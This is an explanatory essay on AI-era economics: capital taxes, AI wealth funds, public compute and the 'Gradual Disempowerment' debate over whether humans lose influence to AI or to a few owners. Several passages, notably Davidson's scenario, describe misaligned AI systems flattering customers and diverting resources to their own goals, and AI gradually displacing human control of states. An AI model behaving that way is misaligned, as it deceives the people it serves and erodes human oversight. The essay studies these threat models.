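To keep both income and power widespread, Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated among countries. Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers would end up paying it. Savers want a certain return after tax, which he puts at perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. If a tax pushes the return below that, they spend their money instead of investing it. Capital becomes scarcer until firms pay enough for it to cover the tax, and less is left for wages. In a competitive economy, for small changes,

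percentage fall in wages = (capital share ÷ labor share) × percentage rise in the cost of capital.

A 1 percent rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 0.7 percent when the labor share is 60 percent, and by about 7 percent when it is 12 percent. The revenue from a small tax on capital roughly equals the total pay workers lose, so giving them all of it would only return them to where they started. An agreement among countries would prevent investors from moving their money abroad, but could not make them save.

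Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth would come mainly from saving. They still think it worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Their case is stronger than Albrecht allows if capital can accumulate without limit. Suppose machines return 20 percent after depreciation however many there are, and savers require 3 percent. A tax that takes half the return leaves 10 percent, so people keep investing. The return before tax can't rise to offset the tax, so the owners bear most of the cost. Accumulation would stop only if the tax took more than 85 percent of the return, leaving savers less than the 3 percent they require.

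Albrecht doubts that returns could stay that high. New AI hardware quickly makes old hardware obsolete, so he estimates that for accumulation to continue forever, machines might have to keep earning 33 percent a year before depreciation. His objection is strongest for the decades when firms still need workers, which is when a government would have to introduce the tax.

A country that raised its tax on capital on its own would also risk losing new investment to other countries. If two countries had equal amounts of capital and only one raised its tax, investors could put all their new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the second country would then have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade if returns were 5 percent, but within a year if they were 100 percent. Governments could tax land and other natural resources without driving them away, but these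 earn only a small part of income.

The economist Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption because he thinks only inequality in consumption matters. In an addition from January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would not stop capital from ending up in very few hands. Such a tax could protect everyone's living standard indefinitely while ordinary people lost all influence over investment.

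### Cash, shares or compute

How a government spends the money matters as much as how it raises it. Suppose that in the two-household example, the government takes a tenth of the owners' income every year, and the owners still spend half of what remains. The government can give the working household cash, which the household spends, or buy machines for it. If it buys machines, the household spends half of the income from them and reinvests the rest. The table shows the results after 30 years.

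| | No tax | Cash | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working household's yearly spending | $243,000 | $375,000 | $661,000 |
| Its part of all capital | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Its spending if the program ends | $243,000 | $243,000 | $661,000 |

Cash helps immediately, while the machines give the household more to spend only after 11 years if they return 20 percent, or about 20 years if they return 10 percent. A person who has just lost a job can't wait that long. But someone who lives on cash payments loses them if the government decides to stop paying. Imas told Patel that he considers this dangerous once people can no longer earn a living, and that he thinks ownership protects them better. A hostile government could confiscate shares too, though it would have to take people's property instead of ending a payment.

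A government that wanted to give everyone shares would have difficulty choosing which ones. Imas and Patel worry that it might choose Anthropic, only for an unknown robotics company to earn the profits. Trammell would use a broad tax to buy shares at market prices, rather than seize them from the few companies that voters have heard of.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in June 2026 that comes closer to seizure. It would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies, worth around 7 trillion dollars (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). A first annual dividend of 5 percent would pay each person about 1,000 dollars, and the fund would also support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The dividend would do little to replace lost wages. It comes to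 about 350 billion dollars, or roughly 1 percent of American output, while compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario for 2030 would take 9 percent.

The bill would change control over investment much more than it would change incomes, because an independent commission could block company decisions it thought would hurt Americans. Citizens would own no shares they could vote or sell, so their influence would depend on who appointed the commission. Kuwait lost its parliament despite having a large fund. Most Americans nevertheless support making AI companies hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026).

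Cameron thinks Silicon Valley companies are too different from the industries behind funds like Norway's for the idea to work. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and a lack of profits. A government that owned half of these companies would have a financial reason to provide that insurance.

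Anthropic proposes investment accounts that would put assets in people's own names. The federal government already funds such accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them first to young adults starting work and to people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. This would help them when they most needed the money, but the people who lost their jobs first would also be the first to sell their claim on the future economy. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend such assets, so that nobody leaves their descendants with nothing.

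Most countries have no giant AI companies to tax. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of Parliament Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the resulting wealth. Poorer countries have more at stake because they have usually caught up by putting cheap labor to better use, which full automation would prevent. Trammell advises them to start buying into the world's AI supply chains now, through a national fund or subsidies for their citizens' investments.

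Public compute would give people a claim on the machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes giving citizens keys to compute, which would let them decide directly how some of the economy's capacity is used. But AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite. At that rate, a fixed set of chips would keep only about a sixth of its value after five years, so a government that wanted citizens to maintain their share of computing power would have to give them part of each new generation of chips.

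## The Gradual Disempowerment argument: prosperous people with little influence

Trammell and Patel worry that a few families could end up owning nearly everything. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes a future in which those families lose control too. It argues that people as a whole can lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI plots against them or seizes power, and each system does what its operator asks.

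Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it. A society that treats its people badly enough eventually fails. AI could remove that limit on mistreatment by doing the work, generating the tax revenue and spreading the ideas.

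### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. The labor share tends toward zero, and people live on dividends or government payments. Fast output growth may hide the change. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into things like computing infrastructure, for purposes that mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares them to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

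Real income is the natural measure of absolute disempowerment. Measuring relative disempowerment requires a share, but the labor share alone isn't enough, because people can also get influence from what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

The distinction also applies outside the economy. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and reach more people than their predecessors did, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture could likewise flourish but be marginal within a mostly machine-made culture. A state that ran on AI might have less crime and better services and still hold elections, while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them.

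Kulveit and his colleagues present the two conditions as a milder and a more extreme outcome, and don't claim that one must lead to the other. But the mechanisms they describe suggest how the milder one could lead to the more extreme one. As people's share of total spending falls, companies focus more on other customers. The state gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines that, unlike soldiers, can't refuse orders, so it has less reason to look after its citizens. AI companies then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that people need to survive fall into neglect.

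The first step is weaker than it sounds. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States. Suppose output rises 100-fold and wages tenfold, as in the standard model of explosive growth, and consumer spending grows as fast as wages. Consumers' share of spending then falls to 7 percent, but companies still sell ten times as much to them as before. A bakery can stay open even if data centers spend more than its customers do, as long as its customers can cover its costs. Whether they can depends on whether richer buyers drive up the price of land and energy.

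Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, criticizes the only economic chart in the Gradual Disempowerment paper, in which wages rise and then collapse. The chart follows a scenario of Korinek and Suh's in which human tasks can only be so complex. Without that limit, people keep a share of income, at least at first. Nottingham hoped that people could use AI to keep extending their abilities, but came to accept Trammell's point that high wages are a reason to automate the new work too. In any case, relative disempowerment doesn't require wages to collapse.

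### Competition for land and energy

Korinek (2021) argued that land and energy are the main resources that stay scarce in the long run, so their owners receive the gains from AI. In UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he forecasts that superintelligent machines could take so much of these resources that most people fall below subsistence. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) describes an early form of this today. When AI makes production cheap, the lasting profits go to whoever owns the scarce energy or water. Data centers in the United States may at least double their direct water use by 2028.

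How much this threatens people depends on how well they can manage with less land. Suppose the amount of land is fixed and everyone spends a tenth of their income on renting it. People who own no land start with 90 percent of all income, and landowners receive the other 10 percent as rent. Total income then rises 100-fold, but the income of people without land rises only tenfold.

Total spending on land rises 100-fold, and so does the rent on an acre. People without land spend ten times as much on it at 100 times the price, so they end up with a tenth as much. They can also buy ten times as much of everything else. When budget shares are constant, the standard measure of real income multiplies these two changes, each raised to the power of its share of the budget:

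10^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3.

People are more than six times better off by this measure, although wealthier users have taken nine tenths of their land. Total income would have to grow ten-billion-fold to wipe out the gain.

The table extends the example to faster growth. In every row, people's income is ten times its original level, and land is shown as a percentage of the amount they first rented.

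| Growth of total income | Land they rent | Real income | Most land they could rent with their whole income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10% | × 6.3 | 55% |
| 1,000-fold | 1% | × 5.0 | 9% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.1% | × 4.0 | 1% |

The real income column wrongly assumes that more of other goods can always make up for less land. People need land for food, and each person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, however cheap films and medicines become. Suppose people need at least a fifth of the land they used at first. When total income has grown 100-fold, they can still rent that much for about 22 percent of their income. Once it has grown more than about 420-fold, their entire income is too little to rent it. At 1,000-fold, their entire income rents less than half of what they need, so they go hungry even though the standard measure puts their real income at five times its original level.

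Technology can move that point. Suppose land makes up half the cost of a crop, and rents rise 100-fold while other costs stay the same. If farmers can't use less land per ton, the crop costs about 50 times as much, and people with tenfold incomes can afford only a fifth of what they used to eat. If farmers can easily replace land with equipment, the price rises only tenfold. Indoor farms save land, but they need a lot of energy, which AI also uses.

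Ownership matters even more. Someone who owns the land they need pays no rent, and someone who owns more gets richer as rents rise. The state could also reserve land for people who own none. In the example, they need 18 percent of the land, and the forgone rent would be only 1.8 percent of total income, however large the economy became. Absolute disempowerment would therefore be cheap to prevent, if people had enough influence to obtain such a guarantee.

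### A contest for influence

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent:

people's chance = people's spending ÷ (people's spending + rival's spending).

If people and their rival spend the same amount, people have a 50 percent chance of getting the decision they want. If people's spending then rises tenfold and their rival's rises 1,000-fold, people have ten times as much money as before, but their chance falls to 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 percent.

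Spending may have diminishing returns, since a second meeting with a minister adds less than the first. In the table, the same growth is spread over 30 years, with people's spending rising by about 8 percent a year and their rival's by 26 percent. Each of the last three columns shows people's chance of winning under a different assumption about how influence grows with spending.

| Year | Influence proportional to spending | To its square root | To its fourth root |
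|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 32% | 41% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| 30 | 1% | 9% | 24% |

People could also devote more of their income to politics. If they started at 0.1 percent, they could keep an even chance after 30 years by raising their spending to 10 percent of income, provided their rival didn't do the same. People ten times richer could afford that, but each of them would be better off leaving the donations to others.

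Persuasion may work differently because people's attention is limited. In the comments on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one reader imagines that groups on people's side fund 1 percent of the AI systems that produce content and their opponents fund 99 percent. Both sides might still produce content that is about as engaging as possible, and the more appealing message would then win. In that kind of contest, people need enough money to be heard but not as much as their rivals, so their absolute wealth protects them better than the formula suggests.

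Kulveit gives an example that doesn't fit the formula either. He writes that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence the American right, including Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. He uses the example to argue that owners' wealth won't protect their minds from AI-made culture, but it also shows that people with almost no money can have influence.

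### Votes and rights

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a new form of company for AI agents, responds to the disempowerment argument by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Because votes cannot legally be bought, a majority can prevail however much money its opponents have, if its members know what they want and officials carry it out. But money can still change what voters believe and what officials hear between elections.

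Kulveit and his colleagues expect elections to matter less as AI takes over the work of government. In his comments on Davidson's essay, Kulveit writes that the outcome depends on whom the AI systems obey. If they serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If they serve one person, such as the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson replies by asking why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the systems' goals. Kulveit's two cases also leave out systems that obey courts and elected bodies within legal limits, as civil servants are supposed to. It is uncertain whether AI can do that reliably, but Kulveit gives no strong reason to rule it out.

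Rights can also protect people whose share of income is tiny. A pensioner's savings are a negligible part of national wealth, and courts still stop billionaires from taking them. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit objects that economists take such protection for granted. A property right is often just an entry in a database that a company or the state maintains, and it has value only if the state can and will enforce it. States that don't depend on their citizens' work can still respect rights, but in Kuwait, where the government relies on oil revenue, the emir suspended the elected parliament by decree.

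*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The advice is sensible, but some of the evidence from oil states is wrong. The paper lists Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty, although Oman used its oil income to build a welfare state.

### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published the most detailed critique of the paper's economic argument. He points out that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't force owners to give up this income, because they can let AI run a business without interference and still keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies of themselves would lower those wages until they barely covered the cost of running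 the systems, so the systems could save little. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50 percent.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but expects them to lose it to a small human elite. He thinks that elite would have little trouble staying in control if AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended. He reasons that there are only a few leading countries and companies, and that their heads could ask truthful AI advisers where events were going. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

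This objection also exposes a weakness in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), which defines human economic power as people's share of all labor income, including what AI earns. By that definition, people have no economic power once AI does all the work, even if they own and control every machine.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit argues that people could own the income in name only. Britain's tax agency, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king can no longer decide how to spend it, as his medieval predecessors often could. Another reader objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II lost his throne. The history is a poor precedent for a gradual and peaceful loss of control, though it shows that someone can hold legal title to something without controlling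 it.

People may also struggle to hold on to ownership while the economy changes. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that the most valuable assets of the future may be things nobody can buy yet. Owning most of today's capital could be a handicap, because switching to new assets is costly. The usual answer is to buy a little of everything, but one of Kulveit's co-authors replies that the law kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Such rules keep out AI systems as well as ordinary people, so they support Davidson's prediction that wealth will concentrate among the few people with access.

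The co-author's other point, which is harder to answer, is that people depend much more on the state to enforce property rights when nobody can earn a living. A worker who loses their savings can earn more money, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. A hostile government could still confiscate the investments, as it could under other plans to give people shares.

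In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics answer a worry about one part of society by relying on another. When he says people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will need people less, they answer that democratic culture will restrain it. When he says culture could drift too, they turn back to the economy or the state. He argues that AI weakens all three for the same reason, so one may not be able to rescue the others. Davidson asks why the three wouldn't keep one another in good order, since they start out that way. The answer depends on how strong these effects are, which neither of them can say.

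Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument. In his story, companies that deploy slightly misaligned AI outcompete those that don't. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and come to see it as fair that AI spends resources on its own pointless goals. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that keep more than 99 percent of the value they create. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. The story depends on misaligned AI, but most people could lose their influence to a few owners without it.

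### Goods valued for rank

Whether people lose out to AI or to a few rich owners also affects what their money can buy. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's. Examples are a house in the best location, a senior job, and a degree that impresses employers because few people have one. Economic growth can't give everyone more of these, and they go to whoever can outbid the rest.

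People care about rank for some goods and about the absolute amount for others. The economist Robert Frank illustrated this by asking people to choose between two imagined worlds. In one they have a house of 4,000 square feet while others have 6,000, and in the other they have 3,000 while others have 2,000. Most choose the smaller house, which is larger than their neighbors'. When Frank asks the same kind of question about vacations, most would rather have four weeks while others get six than two weeks while others get one.

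AI systems wouldn't compete for every positional good. They have no use for a place at a famous school, and few people would feel poor because a data center had a larger budget than theirs. But AI companies might want well-located land and access to ministers, and human owners might want all of these things. People who care about rank could therefore be worse off under the concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel describe than if machines owned the same wealth.

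Others think rising absolute wealth is enough, because safety, health and free time are worth having however much other people have, and AI might make them cheap. Davidson expects that even living indefinitely would cost little for anyone with decent savings today. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that people will probably lose their influence but argues that this needn't be bad if it happens peacefully. The commenter writes that someone loyal to the human species will regret its shrinking share, but someone who also cares about the interests of AI systems may not.

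This view is reasonable for people who care only about their own standard of living, as long as that standard is secure. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubts it would be. A tiny part of the owners' wealth could keep everyone alive, but the owners or the state might prefer to spend even that on something else, such as AI systems they considered more admirable than people. In the example, securing people's land would take only 1.8 percent of income, but nothing forces anyone to pay it.

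### Resistance and timing

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as bystanders, with each loss of influence leading to the next and little resistance. Jedlička expects people to fight over AI well before it makes them dispensable. He cites the machine-breakers of industrial Britain and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than weavers did. Disempowerment is also unlikely to be as global as the paper suggests, because countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies.

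These criticisms weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. But Jedlička's examples come from economies that still needed workers, and even there the Swing rioters got nothing for themselves. The screenwriters went on strike while studios had no replacement for them. Jedlička also expects a rival bloc of owners, employees and suppliers who depend on AI companies and would defend them. Conflict makes the outcome harder to predict, but the people AI replaces wouldn't necessarily win.

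Resistance is more likely to work if it comes early. Davidson thinks people can wait, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and future AI can help solve it. Kulveit argues that by the time stronger AI systems can help, weaker ones will already have changed the institutions that build and direct them. In the contest where influence is proportional to spending, people's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 18 percent in the first ten years, while their spending more than doubles. They could easily put off acting during those years because they would be getting richer.

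Losing most of one's influence is also different from losing it forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. Someone with a 1 percent chance each year of winning back a lost right would have about an even chance of regaining it within 70 years. But if opponents could then challenge the right again under the same odds, they would have a 99 percent chance of taking it away.
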